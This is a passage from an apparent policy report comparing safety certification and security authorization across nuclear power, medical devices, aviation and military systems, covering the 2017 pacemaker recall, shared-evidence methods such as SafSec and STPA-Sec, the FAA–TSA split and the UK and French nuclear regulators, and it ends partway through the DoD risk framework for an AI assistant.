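Several of the examples concern people who have to move quickly. After a fire, a plant may depend on an operator walking to a valve and closing it by hand. Its safety analysis "takes credit" for this, meaning it assumes the operator will close the valve in time. The NRC warns that if the route crosses the guards' fields of fire, the operator may arrive late or not at all, which would invalidate the analysis.

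Suppose the safety analysis allows an operator 20 minutes to close a valve, and drills show that the job takes 14. A new security fence adds a four-minute detour, which leaves two minutes to spare. If the operator also has to wait five minutes until the guards can let anyone cross, the valve closes three minutes too late. No equipment has failed, and the fence and the guards' positions may both look sound to security staff who consider them separately.

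Safety rules can also weaken the guard force. If a crane is about to lift a heavy load over a guard post, the plant has to evacuate the post, which leaves part of the site unwatched unless another post covers it. A barrier meant to stop attackers may also slow the guards or block their view.

Designers of electric locks must also decide what happens when the power fails. A lock that opens lets in intruders as well as operators, while one that stays shut keeps both out. The A320's cockpit door unlocks but stays closed. The choice is harder at a nuclear plant, because the plant must survive a loss of grid power and an attacker might cut the supply on purpose. The NRC asks plants to review any work that could interrupt the main power to their security systems.

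### The pacemaker update

In August 2017 the FDA announced a voluntary recall of 465,000 pacemakers in the United States made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott had recently bought. *465,000 Pacemakers Recalled on Hacking Fears* (Morris, 2017) reported that the devices had weaknesses that could let hackers reprogram them. An attacker could in theory make a device pace too quickly or run down its battery. Patients could have new firmware, the software built into the device, installed by radio at a clinic without having the device removed.

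Updating Abbott's pacemakers would close a security weakness, but changing a working implant carried a safety risk. The FDA, which had approved the pacemakers, also approved the update, so one authority weighed both risks. Installation took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported that Abbott advised extra precautions for patients who depend on the device for their heartbeat.

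CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* gives the malfunction rates St. Jude saw in earlier firmware updates. The table applies these rates to all affected patients, as if everyone had accepted the update. The worldwide figures include 280,000 devices outside the United States, a number Abbott gave the BBC, according to the technology blog ePanorama.

| Malfunction | Earlier rate | US patients (465,000) | Worldwide (745,000) |
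|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update; the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 | 1,199 |
| Loss of the patient's settings | 0.023% | 107 | 171 |
| Loss of diagnostic data | None reported | 0 | 0 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 | 22 |

Most of these malfunctions would leave the patient no worse off or would be easy for a clinician to correct. The serious cases are the 14 Americans whose pacemakers would stop working. The American Hospital Association (2017) reported no known case of harm from the security weaknesses, and the Department of Homeland Security said that an attacker would need "high skill" to exploit them.

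If an attack did as much harm as a failed update, the update would be worthwhile only if hackers would otherwise have disabled more than 14 of the US devices, or about one in 33,000, over their remaining life. The threshold is probably lower in practice, because medical staff are present if a pacemaker fails during an update in a clinic, whereas an attack could happen anywhere. The estimate of 14 is also rough. The FDA said that only a very small number of St. Jude devices had ever lost all function after an update, and a rate based on so few cases could easily be several times too high or too low. Nobody had a comparable figure for attacks, so it was unclear whether they were likely enough to justify the update.

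The FDA advised doctors to discuss the risks with each patient at the next scheduled visit and decide together whether to install the update. Abbott expected some patients to keep the old firmware. Pacemakers made from 28 August 2017 came with the new version installed, which removed the conflict for future patients because a failed installation in a factory harms nobody.

### Security patches and safety approval

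Regulators approve one version of a product on evidence about that version. Any change may invalidate part of the evidence, so the manufacturer must work out what the change affects and repeat the relevant tests. More dangerous software requires more retesting, which encourages manufacturers to make few changes and group them together. Security encourages the opposite, because known weaknesses need prompt fixes and attackers can learn where to look from a published patch.

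A faulty patch tends to do its damage at installation or soon after, but the risk of attack continues for as long as the weakness remains. Suppose a hospital could install a patch on its 1,000 infusion pumps today, with a 0.5% chance that a hidden defect will disable them all. Two months of testing would cut that chance to 0.05%. Testing first is the better choice only if the chance of an attack disabling all the pumps during those two months is below 0.45%. The hospital might reasonably wait while the weakness is obscure, but waiting may become the more dangerous choice once someone publishes a working exploit.

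The FDA exempts most security-only changes from a new submission, so manufacturers can usually patch a device without waiting for the regulator. They still have to check the patch because, as the pacemaker update shows, even a patch made for a good reason could stop a device from working.

Another approach is to block access without changing the approved software, as the port locks on Bombardier jets did. The locks avoided software retesting, but the FAA's order still came years after the remedy, so retesting is only one cause of delay.

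The one-way data links at nuclear plants also make an unpatched weakness harder to reach. The NRC notes that digital equipment is increasingly found in parts of safety systems that once had none. Measures that protect this equipment can create new hazards. For example, a login screen on a pump controller might keep out an intruder but also delay an operator who has forgotten the password during an emergency.

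Designers can make later patches easier by putting the protection that needs frequent updates in a separate component. On the business jet with the wireless gateway, engineers could update a message filter in the gateway without changing the flight management computer. The applicant would still have to show that a faulty filter could not endanger the aircraft, but would have far less software to retest.

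## Can the same evidence support both approvals?

Safety and security reviewers ask for many of the same things, such as written requirements, a design that follows from them, test reports and a record of every change. A manufacturer that needs both approvals would rather prepare this evidence once. Engineers have tried for more than 20 years to use one body of evidence for both approvals, and have had more success with single components than with whole systems.

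### Comparing DO-178B with the Common Criteria

In 2002 Jim Alves-Foss, Bob Rinker and Carol Taylor compared DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, with the Common Criteria, the security standard for IT products. Their draft explained what developers already following DO-178B would have to do to reach evaluation assurance level (EAL) 5, the third-highest of the Common Criteria's seven levels. A companion paper merged the two procedures into one. *Recommendations for Security and Safety Co-engineering* (Paul, 2016), a survey for a European research project, describes this work.

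Much of the material overlapped. For many requirements, developers only had to add security considerations to work they were doing anyway, or follow a stricter method. Three classes of Common Criteria evidence had no counterpart in DO-178B:

- guidance documents, which users and administrators need in order to run the product securely;
- delivery and operation, which covers how the product reaches the customer unaltered and how the customer installs it;
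- vulnerability assessment, in which evaluators look for ways to defeat the product.

Adding guidance and delivery mostly requires more documents and procedures. Vulnerability assessment is harder to add because its results can force a redesign. RTCA has since built this kind of comparison into its own security standard, DO-356A, whose mapping tables match security assurance objectives with objectives in the safety standards. An applicant can therefore cite existing evidence instead of repeating the work. Refutation, the attempt to break the protection, still requires new work.

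Assurance levels are harder to match than requirements. Paul recounts Dewar's example, from a 2008 workshop paper, of Windows 2000, which held a Common Criteria certificate at EAL 4. That level corresponds in some respects to DO-178B level A, the strictest software level. But a Common Criteria level describes only how closely evaluators examined the security functions that the vendor listed, so it is no evidence about the rest of the product.

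### Kernels with both certificates

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and processor time. A separation kernel divides one computer into partitions, and programs in different partitions can communicate only through channels the designer has approved. Safety engineers want this separation to keep a fault in a minor program from disturbing a critical one, and security engineers want it to keep an intruder in one partition from reaching the others.

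*Combining Safety and Security Certifications*, a 2006 Aviation Today column by the sales chief of a software supplier, described kernels then entering the market as "certifiable" to safety level A and to at least security level EAL 6+, which was a forecast. In 2008 the US evaluation scheme certified one, Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B, at EAL 6+, but the certificate covered only one version on one processor card. Aircraft makers were already using that kernel in level A systems.

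PikeOS, another kernel with a DO-178B certification, followed a similar path. *From a DO-178B Certified Separation Kernel to Common Criteria Security Certification* (Blasum and Tverdyshev, 2011) describes how the team worked with an evaluation laboratory on a security target, the document that lists the properties evaluators will check. The team began with a template for separation kernels and later wrote the target without one. It also found that the two schemes emphasize slightly different things in how developers present their evidence. DO-178B is designed for one rigorous process covering an entire product, usually a small or new one, whereas the Common Criteria were also meant for existing systems that vendors improve step by step.

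Evaluators also lack instructions at the highest assurance levels. EURO-MILS's *Technical Analysis of Available Assurance Techniques*, from a European project on partitioned systems, found that evaluators could handle EAL 5 with the common methodology but needed additional guidance for EAL 6. It identified a further gap at EAL 7. In a later report, EURO-MILS (2015) warned that the effort of evaluating a system as one piece grows exponentially with its complexity. It proposed evaluating components separately and combining the results, which a certified kernel makes possible.

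### One claim in both files

In an invented example, a designer puts two programs on one aircraft computer. The messaging program handles satellite traffic and needs only level D, while the route program needs level B. The designer claims that the messaging partition cannot write to the route partition.

The safety file needs this claim because a bug in the messaging program could otherwise overwrite the route. The developer would then have to raise that program to level B as well and meet 69 objectives instead of 26. The security file needs the claim because an intruder would reach the messaging program first.

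Much of the same evidence can support both approvals. The kernel keeps a table of the memory pages that each partition may write to, and the processor blocks every other write. Reviewers check that the messaging partition's list contains no pages that hold the route. Testers then run a program in the messaging partition that tries to write to every page. For 4 gigabytes of memory in 4-kilobyte pages, that takes about a million attempts, which a computer finishes quickly. The design description, the review and the test report can go into both the safety and security files unchanged.

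Each file also needs evidence of its own. The safety engineers ask what happens if a hardware fault corrupts the table, and the security engineers ask whether anyone can make the kernel change it. Programs request services from the kernel through calls, and a single call with two 32-bit inputs has about 18 billion billion possible combinations. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take some 585,000 years. Safety testers therefore try a sample, which can miss a combination that the designers overlooked and an attacker could use. So the security team studies the calls for weaknesses, sends them large amounts of malformed input, looks for devices that can write to memory without passing through the table, and checks that nobody could swap the kernel before installation.

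A mathematical proof can cover every combination at once. *No safety without cyber security* (2020), a blog post by the computer scientist Gernot Heiser, describes seL4, a kernel whose developers have proved that its code meets its specification. Such a proof would strengthen both the safety and security files, as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

Other claims support only one of the approvals. Suppose the computer's power supply has failed 20 times in 3 million flight hours. The safety engineers use that rate, one failure per 150,000 hours, in their calculation. It doesn't help the security engineers, because it does not cover deliberate shutdowns. Evidence about what a design blocks can often be used for both approvals, unlike evidence about how often parts fail.

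### SafSec

SafSec was an attempt to share evidence across whole military systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's procurement agency funded it to cut the cost and effort of safety certification and security accreditation for future avionics and upgrades to aircraft in service. Accreditation was the British counterpart of a security authorization.

The SafSec standard, published by the software company Praxis in 2006, left the existing rules in place. A developer had to show that "the system is demonstrably dependable", a goal that covered reliability and maintainability as well as safety and security. The standard divided this goal into 17 requirements. Developers presented their argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram notation that links each goal to smaller goals and finally to evidence. The safety certifier and the security accreditor could then each use the same argument when applying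 their own rules.

In *Combining Security and Safety Principles in Practice*, Cockram and Lautieri (2007) tried the method on a sanitised version of a command system that allocates personnel in a battle area. They wrote a contract for the boundary of each software module, specifying its safety and security properties. Security measures supported parts of the safety argument, and safety techniques supported parts of the accreditation. They concluded that the notation suited both purposes. However, both worked for Praxis, and a worked example is a much easier test than convincing two sceptical officials to approve a real aircraft.

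The safety and security rules were changing while Praxis developed SafSec, and the standard seems to have had little effect on everyday practice. *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors*, a UK advisory for defence projects, states that clear examples of combining these needs under the ministry's newer "Secure by Design" approach had been missing until then. About 20 years after SafSec, British defence researchers were again working on prototypes. *Secure by design through integrated security, safety and human factors* (2026) describes a project funded by Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory. The project team built a prototype for aligning the three kinds of analysis and applied it to one sample defence specification.

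### Security-informed safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets its safety requirements. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) goes claim by claim through the outline of a safety case for a device such as an infusion pump, and examines what happens to the argument when analysts account for people who intend harm.

| Claim in the safety case | What security adds |
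|---|---|
| The delivered device matches the one that evaluators examined | Someone may have altered it in the supply chain |
| Staff have configured it correctly | Control over who can reach the configuration tools, and more independent checks |
| It will stay safe in future | Attackers improve and protections weaken, which may shorten the device's working life |
| The developers have dealt with its vulnerabilities | A development tool might insert malicious code or hide what it finds |
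| No matching claim | The device does not leak information that would help an attacker |

Most of the original claims remain, but several need new evidence to support them. Bloomfield and his co-authors concluded that a significant portion of the case would have to address security explicitly, and that some designs would have to change. They also matched claims to entries in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, so that evidence for the argument could also show compliance with a security standard.

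Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly (2017), in *From Safety Cases to Security Cases*, asked whether the form of argument used in safety cases also works for security alone. They found that the differences between safety and security did not appear insurmountable and that security cases seemed compatible with typical evaluation processes.

British organizations have begun to use the approach. The University of York's *General guidance* describes a trial of a variant of Hazop, a long-established safety method, on a test vehicle. In a Hazop, a team applies guide words such as "late" or "missing" to each flow in a system and asks what could go wrong. The York trial added malicious acts to the list of possible causes. NPSA's *Rail code of practice for security-informed safety* applies the approach to railways. Its publication suggests official support but does not show how well the approach works.

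### STPA-Sec

William Young and Nancy Leveson developed STPA-Sec as an extension of Leveson's safety method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Instead of sharing finished evidence, it has safety and security analysts share most of the analysis. For the reactor valve, the steps would run as follows:

1. The analysts name the losses they must prevent, here a burst vessel, and the conditions that could lead to them.
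2. They draw the control structure. The sensor reports the temperature to the controller, which commands the valve.
3. They ask how each command could be dangerous: if it is missing, if it comes when it shouldn't, if it comes too early or too late, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. A late command to close the valve could burst the vessel.
4. They look for causes. The sensor may have drifted, or an intruder may be sending the controller false temperatures.

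STPA-Sec considers deliberate acts only at step 4, so the first three steps can support both approvals, and analysts don't have to guess at the outset who might attack. But the method only identifies the false temperature as a danger. Testers must still determine how hard it would be to fake one, and engineers must supply the sensor's failure rate. When Young and Leveson introduced the method, the evidence for it came from case studies, and a formal comparison with conventional security teams was still under way.

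### Is safety void without security?

In a 2013 paper subtitled "If it's not secure, it's not safe", Bloomfield and his co-authors argue that safety systems now use ordinary commercial hardware and network equipment, that the supposed gap between them and the outside world often doesn't exist, and that an attacker can defeat barriers that the safety case treats as independent. *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, a systematic literature review by Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević, also starts from the premise that a connected system can't be safe unless it is secure. Heiser reasons that isolation between programs gives no protection if an attacker can compromise the operating system.

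Others defend security as a discipline of its own. Eames and Moffett studied the requirements for an air traffic control system in 1999 and found that safety and security teams working in isolation risked producing conflicting requirements. They still advised against merging the two processes, because each field had developed its own tools and skills, and the compromises in a single method could leave risks unnoticed. They preferred two sets of requirements with deliberate links between them. *AQUAS* (Favaro, Mazzini and colleagues, 2018) describes a European project that works this way, with separate processes that meet at planned "interaction points".

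Some evidence also suggests that the slogan is too strong. A 2009 analysis by Hansen, which Paul summarizes, found that most standard safety protocols had weak security. But Hansen judged that an attacker was unlikely to disable the safety function. The most likely result was that the equipment would shut down into a safe state, which would interrupt production but endanger nobody. This applies only where stopping is safe, as it is for many factory machines but not for an aircraft in flight.

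The two positions are mostly compatible. A safety conclusion about a connected system rests on an assumption about attackers, and someone has to justify that assumption. The safety engineer need not be the one who tests it. Many safety specialists have little security experience, which is a good reason to give that job to someone else.

### How well have the joint methods been tested?

The methods are much better described than tested. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) presents software that combines fault trees, which trace how faults lead to a hazard, with attack trees, which do the same for an attacker's steps. Its developers had not evaluated the tool in earlier published work because of the effort involved. They have now run an experiment and a two-hour workshop in which specialists gave their opinions of the approach. All the participants had at least three years'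 experience in safety modelling, but some had only one year in security, so their approval is better evidence that the tool suits safety engineers than that it would catch an attack.

*Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) reviewed the literature on structured security arguments. It found a wide variety of approaches but no systematic assessment of how well they achieve conformance with specific standards. Manufacturers would most want that assessment, because even a well-constructed joint safety and security argument is of little use if the certifier does not accept it.

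Practical guidance is also recent. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) offers a framework for a joint safety and security argument because little guidance existed on how to structure one. The club's working group is still writing advice on judging risk where the two fields meet. According to *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025) from BSI, the British standards body, the principles are already well described but a clear practical guide is needed.

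Hard cost figures are even scarcer, although cost was a main motive for this work. The Aviation Today column called the extra effort of a security certificate "both manageable and affordable" but gave no amount. Embedded Computing Design's *Why is Common Criteria Security Certification Useful*, a trade article, claims that companies save a lot of time and money by building on an operating system with both certificates.

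The nearest thing to a measurement comes from applying Hazop, a safety analysis technique, to security. According to Paul, researchers who used it to look for security threats in Intel products in 2009 identified significantly more test cases per week than with the usual approach, which included brainstorming. An earlier doctoral thesis on security protocols found that Hazop made the analysis more thorough but took considerable effort. Neither project measured what a company saves when two approvals share evidence. Measuring that would require taking comparable products through both approvals, some jointly and some separately, and few manufacturers would pay for that at the higher assurance levels.

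## Does it matter whether one authority or two decide?

In US civil aviation and medical device approval, one agency in each field judges safety and security in a single decision. Other systems give the two decisions to separate bodies, and a few governments have switched from one arrangement to the other. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States took airport and airline security away from its aviation safety agency. Britain did the opposite for nuclear power in 2007, when it moved security into the safety regulator.

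### Taking security away from the FAA

Until the September 11 attacks, the FAA set security rules as well as safety rules. Airlines screened passengers and baggage, usually through contractors, and airports controlled access to their secure areas. Two weeks after the attacks, Kenneth Mead, the Transportation Department's inspector general, urged senators in *Actions Needed to Improve Aviation Security* to consider putting the security system under one federal body or non-profit corporation. In late 1998 and early 1999, his staff had tried to enter secure areas at eight major airports. They succeeded in 68% of their tests and boarded aircraft 117 times.

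Mead mainly argued that nobody in the system had security as their principal job. The FAA had other missions, and the airlines and airports faced economic pressures. A specialist body could train screeners to one national standard, work closely with the intelligence agencies and change procedures without a lengthy rulemaking.

The 9/11 Commission later similarly described the FAA's "sometimes conflicting mandate" to regulate safety and security while also promoting the aviation industry. The agency's leaders focused on operations and safety, and its administrator did not routinely read the daily intelligence. On the day of the attacks, the FAA's no-fly list held 12 names, while a State Department list of known and suspected terrorists held about 60,000. The longtime head of the FAA's security division testified that he first heard of the State Department list at a Commission hearing in 2004.

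Much of this evidence concerns cost and delay more than safety. Airlines pressed the FAA to limit what security cost them. A 1993 proposal to ban all knives from cabins failed partly because the extra false alarms would have made checkpoints more congested. The clearest conflict with safety was over the cockpit door, because FAA rules required easy access through it in an emergency. An agency with no safety duties might have been just as lax about knives if it cared about the industry's growth.

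The *Aviation and Transportation Security Act*, signed on 19 November 2001, created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Security*, the FAA's security responsibilities passed to TSA on 17 February 2002, and TSA joined the new Department of Homeland Security in March 2003. The reform only partly separated safety from security. TSA took over the security of airports and airline operations, but the FAA kept aircraft certification and still decides whether an aircraft's own systems are secure enough to fly.

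Creating a new agency did not necessarily end industry pressure on regulators. *17 Years of Inquiries*, an opinion article in the trade publication SecurityInfoWatch, argues that industry influence on the FAA carried over to TSA, which had little power to resist it.

### What GAO found in 2026

Aircraft now exchange data with airlines, airports and air traffic control, so it has become harder to tell where the FAA's responsibilities end and the TSA's begin. In 2024 Congress required GAO to examine how the two agencies divide the work. GAO audited them from August 2024 to July 2026. It compared their strategies with the cybersecurity framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and checked the security authorizations of eight FAA computer systems. It also questioned 11 manufacturers, airlines, industry groups and researchers, who were not a representative sample.

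GAO found that the FAA had defined which of its offices were responsible for which cybersecurity goals, but TSA had not. TSA's main cybersecurity planning document dates from 2018, no longer matches its parent department's strategy, and names no office responsible for carrying it out. Three of the 11 organizations had trouble understanding TSA's role in aviation cybersecurity, and three others said a March 2023 TSA order had caused confusion.

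The 2023 order required certain airports and airlines to protect their "critical systems", which TSA defined as any IT, industrial control or business service whose compromise could disrupt operations. Read literally, that could include the computers on an aircraft, which the FAA already regulated. TSA worked with the FAA on an explanation, but did not publish it until February 2024. It excluded anything that contributes to an aircraft's airworthiness, so an airline could treat its crew scheduling system as TSA's responsibility and a laptop that loads flight software as the FAA's. Later that year Congress gave the FAA exclusive authority over the cybersecurity of civil aircraft, which some of the organizations said had helped.

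The confusion did not come from a lack of communication between the agencies. The FAA and TSA run a joint task force with the Defense Department, whose three chairs met weekly from June 2020 to April 2025, and GAO judged that the two agencies had followed all eight of its recommended practices for collaboration. Airlines needed the published explanation and the new law to know which rule applied to which computer, and neither required merging the agencies.

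GAO's favourable judgment of aircraft certification extended to the FAA's process for authorizing its own ground systems. For the ground systems, however, GAO also checked whether staff had followed the process. FAA rules require a full assessment before a system starts operating, a partial one every year and a new authorization every three years. Only one of the eight systems had a current assessment:

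- Two had never had an initial authorization, although they were in use.
- Four had missed their annual assessment.
- One had missed its annual assessments and had gone without a new authorization since at least fiscal year 2022.

GAO drew seven of the eight at random within categories and chose the other deliberately, but eight results are too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole agency. They do show that an agency can have a sound written procedure and still do poorly in practice. GAO did not test aircraft certification case by case in this way.

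Another finding concerns a conflict between safety and security that a single agency, the FAA, settled internally. An earlier inspector general's report had found that 62 of 85 groups of air traffic systems lacked near real-time monitoring for cyberattacks because of concerns about air traffic and safety. By June 2026, FAA officials reported that 20 of the 62 had monitoring, one was out of service, six were unsuitable for it, and work on the other 35 was continuing. The FAA may have been right to be cautious about adding software to live air traffic equipment. But the agency responsible for safety was also accepting the security risk, and pressure to revisit that choice came from an outside auditor.

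GAO made four recommendations to the FAA, mostly on planning and budget reporting. It made one to TSA, to update the 2018 document and define its roles. Both agencies' parent departments agreed. Homeland Security said TSA would act after the department had aligned its own strategy with the President's. CSC 2.0, which continues the work of a cybersecurity commission that Congress set up, has recommended that the FAA and TSA harmonize their requirements.

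### Britain's merged nuclear regulator

In the United States, the NRC decides on both reactor safety and plant security. In Britain until 2007, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, part of the Health and Safety Executive, regulated safety, and the Office for Civil Nuclear Security, part of the trade ministry, regulated security. That year the government moved the security office into the Executive's nuclear directorate, along with the office for safeguards, the checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

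*Creation of the Statutory Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)* (2011), an impact assessment by DECC, then the energy ministry, lists the government's reasons for the merger as more consistent regulation, less duplication, and fewer separate bodies for each plant to deal with. The merged directorate became the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in April 2011, at first as an agency of the Executive. The Energy Act 2013 then made it an independent body. According to a policy brief on the UK government's *Energy Act*, the ONR's five areas are safety, security, safeguards, the transport of radioactive material, and health and safety on nuclear sites.

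DECC wrote that the 2007 transfer had "proved successful" in practical terms, but offered no measure of success. After the transfer, the minister remained legally responsible for functions that the regulator performed under a series of agreements. The 2008 review that prompted ONR's independence had examined safety but not security. DECC's central estimate was that independence would bring £82.4 million in benefits over ten years at a cost of £56.7 million. Those benefits would come from restarting reactors sooner after outages and avoiding a month's delay to the first new one, not from deciding safety and security together.

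Britain merged authority over nuclear safety and security but kept the specialists in separate divisions. ONR's *Regulatory Directorate Structure*, an organization chart, shows one chief inspector above divisions for operating plants, new reactors, and security and safeguards. The security division approves each site's security plan, and its head reports to the energy minister every year, according to ONR's *Nuclear Industries Security Regulations*. This direct line to the government would let the division's head raise a concern outside the regulator's ordinary chain of command.

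### France's separate arrangements

France has kept nuclear security outside the safety authority, which until the end of 2024 was the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN). According to ASN's report for 2018, the minister for ecological transition was responsible, through a senior defence and security official, for protection against malicious acts. ASN considered safety and security distinct but closely linked, and said the authorities cooperated closely.

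The French division is less complete than it looks, because ministers also take the major safety decisions, such as whether a company may build or operate a reactor, on ASN's advice. On 1 January 2025, a new authority, ASNR, took over ASN's role and the state's technical institute for nuclear safety. This put safety advice and safety oversight in one organization, which is a different change from Britain's.

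The IAEA has reviewed France several times, using separate services for safety and security. For safety, ASN's *"IRRS" international audit mission* (2017) reports that experts made 46 recommendations and suggestions in 2014. When they returned in October 2017, they found that France had carried out 40, counting some still in progress, and had significantly strengthened its oversight. For security, World Nuclear News' *France has robust nuclear security regime, says IAEA* describes a two-week follow-up to a 2011 mission, which found a strong French commitment to nuclear security.

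These reviews show that a country can divide responsibility for safety and security and satisfy international experts on both. Each judged one field against international expectations, so neither compared France with a country that has a single regulator. Governments also invite the missions themselves. France postponed its next safety review from March 2024 to 2027 because the reform would have made parts of it obsolete, according to ASNR's *French National Report for the 10th Review Meeting in 2026* (2025). The new authority will have operated for at least two years before the IAEA examines it.

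French members of parliament were less satisfied. Their 2018 inquiry concluded that the country's nuclear installations had "an original flaw": their designers had not planned for a terrorist-style attack, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *French commission highlights safety concerns*. Its 33 proposals included more police at nuclear sites and stronger powers for ASN. The split between ASN and the ministry can hardly have caused the flaw. France's 32 oldest operating reactors had an average age of 42 years in December 2024, so their designs predate both the split and ASN itself. At most, the divided system was slow to correct the flaw.

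### Two signatures on a military aircraft

US military aircraft need two approvals from different officials. Each service has an airworthiness authority, an engineering organization that certifies that a specific configuration of an aircraft is safe to fly within stated limits. A separate authorizing official, who cannot certify airworthiness, decides on cybersecurity grounds whether to grant the aircraft's computers an authority to operate. The airworthiness engineers cannot waive that authorization.

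An invented example shows how separate safety and security approvals can hold each other up. A transport aircraft receives weather and route updates over a radio link, and someone publishes a weakness in the link's software. The authorizing official gives the squadron 60 days to install a patch before the aircraft's authority to operate lapses. The patch changes software that the airworthiness approval covers, so engineers need 120 days to repeat the airworthiness tests. From day 60 to day 120, the squadron can keep the old software and lose the authority to operate, or install the patch and lose the airworthiness approval.

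The officials can agree on a temporary solution, such as extending the authority on condition that crews switch the link off. But then the crews lose their weather updates, and the airworthiness engineers have to assess that loss as well. Security checks can also delay a safety fix. If the engineers want to correct an autopilot error within 30 days, the new software may come from a development system that the security assessors have never examined, and the authorizing official may want that system checked before any aircraft receives the software.

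This arrangement causes delay, but a less visible problem is that each official accepts only part of the risk. For example, the airworthiness engineers might assume that only authorized staff can load software, while the security assessors treat the loading device as ground equipment and leave it out of their assessment. Both officials could then sign in good faith although nobody has checked the device. Only a commander above both officials is in a position to weigh the total risk, and that commander may not know about the gap.

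GAO's audits of weapon cybersecurity show that a formal approval process did not produce secure weapons. In October 2018 GAO reported that testers had found mission-threatening weaknesses in nearly all the systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one case, two testers gained access in an hour and full control within a day. Another programme had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment. In March 2021 GAO found more expertise and more testing, but some contracts still left out cybersecurity requirements or any way to verify them. A contractor may then fulfil its contract with a weak design, and the authorizing official has to accept it or demand expensive changes late in the programme.

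These audits covered many kinds of weapon, not only aircraft, and GAO did not examine whether one official would have done better than two. The Defense Department paid little attention to weapon cybersecurity until about 2014, so many of the weak designs date from before the security authorization had much influence.

### Independence and expertise against gaps and delay

Mead argued for a separate security body on grounds of independence and expertise. Expertise doesn't require a separate authority, since ONR and the NRC have both employed security specialists in dedicated security offices. Independence is a stronger reason, because a security division inside a safety regulator can be overruled without anyone outside knowing, whereas a separate official can refuse to sign. But the pressures that weakened aviation security before 2001 came largely from the industry, and a separate security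 agency would face them too. Britain kept nuclear safety and security together in one regulator and tried to protect it from promoters of nuclear power.

A second signature may also add less protection than it seems. If two reviewers look for the same flaw and each misses it one time in five, both will miss it only one time in 25, provided their mistakes are independent. But safety and security officials mostly look for different flaws, so usually only one of them is equipped to find a given flaw, and the chance of missing it stays at one in five. The second official still adds to the risk of delay. If each official wrongly holds up one sound system in ten, independently of the other, together they hold up 19 in 100.

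The record only partly supports the argument that a single authority would avoid gaps, duplication and unclear responsibility. TSA's 2023 order shows how responsibility can be unclear between two agencies, but gaps also occur within one. The NRC regulated both safety and security when its inspectors noticed that some plants could miss the security effects of short temporary changes, and the FAA left its own ground systems without current authorizations. In both cases, someone outside the office that did the work found the problem.

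On this evidence, the number of authorities matters less than whether the boundary between them is written down, whether anyone has to check what crosses it, and who decides when the two sides disagree. A single authority can settle disagreements more easily because one person is in charge. Two authorities need a rule or a common superior, and the FAA and TSA have been in different departments since 2003.

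### Why the comparisons cannot isolate the split

Every government that has changed the number of authorities made other changes at the same time, and countries and sectors with different numbers of authorities also differ in many other ways.

| Case | Arrangement | What else changed or differed |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation from 2001 | Security moves from the FAA to TSA | Federal screeners, explosives screening of checked bags, more air marshals, stronger cockpit doors, and about $5.2 billion for aviation security in fiscal 2002 |
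| British nuclear power from 2007 | Security moves into the safety regulator | Higher pay for safety inspectors, new offices to help recruitment, later independence from the civil service |
| French nuclear power | Ministry handles security, separate authority oversees safety | One company runs all 57 reactors, which share one designer; ministers take the major safety decisions |
| US military aircraft | Two officials sign | State adversaries, secrecy, and a government that is both operator and certifier |

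Governments also choose their arrangements for reasons that affect the results. Congress created TSA because an attack had exposed severe weaknesses, so security would probably have received more attention and money under any agency. The military faces more capable attackers than airlines do, so it would probably find more weaknesses however it arranged its approvals.

Counting attacks doesn't help much either, because they are too rare. There were no hijackings within the United States in the decade before September 2001, so an evaluator using that record in August 2001 would have rated the FAA's security work a success. The published audits and peer reviews instead check whether an organization has the procedures that experts recommend.

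Repeated tests of the defences would give better evidence. Mead's staff got into secure areas in 68% of their attempts, which was a usable baseline. Repeating the same tests at airports that had changed authority and at others still waiting to change might have separated the effect of the new agency from that of new staff and equipment. But TSA took over the FAA's security responsibilities on a single day, which left no airports to compare.

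## What does the security authorization of an AI system examine today?

Every digital system that the US Defense Department runs, from an office server to a missile, needs a security authorization before it starts operating, and this includes AI systems. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also has rules on how AI models should perform. An official can stop a deployment by refusing the security authorization, but most of the performance rules give nobody that power.

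### The seven steps

US agencies authorize their systems under the Risk Management Framework, which NIST wrote. The military version is in the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), an instruction that applies to all the armed services. Suppose the Army wants an assistant that answers mechanics' questions about vehicle repairs. A language model in a cloud service reads the technical manuals and writes the answers. The authorization has seven steps:

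1. The Army prepares by appointing an authorizing official and drawing the system's boundary, here around the model, its servers and the stored manuals.
2. The staff categorize the system by how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. Leaked manuals could help an enemy, altered ones could cripple vehicles, and an outage would send mechanics back to paper.
3. They select security controls, such as login rules, encryption and activity logs, and adapt them to the system.
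4. Engineers implement the controls and record how they did it.
5. An assessor checks whether the controls work as intended. The staff list the remaining weaknesses in a plan of action, with dates for fixing them.
6. The authorizing official reads the security plan, the assessment report and the plan of action, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The official can authorize the system, authorize it with conditions, allow it only for testing, or refuse.
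7. The staff monitor the system for as long as it runs, and the official can revisit the decision.

NIST's catalogue contains more than 1,000 controls, and most military systems need several hundred of them, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. An authorization covers particular people using a system for a particular mission. The Navy would need its own authorization to use the same assistant, although it could reuse the Army's evidence.

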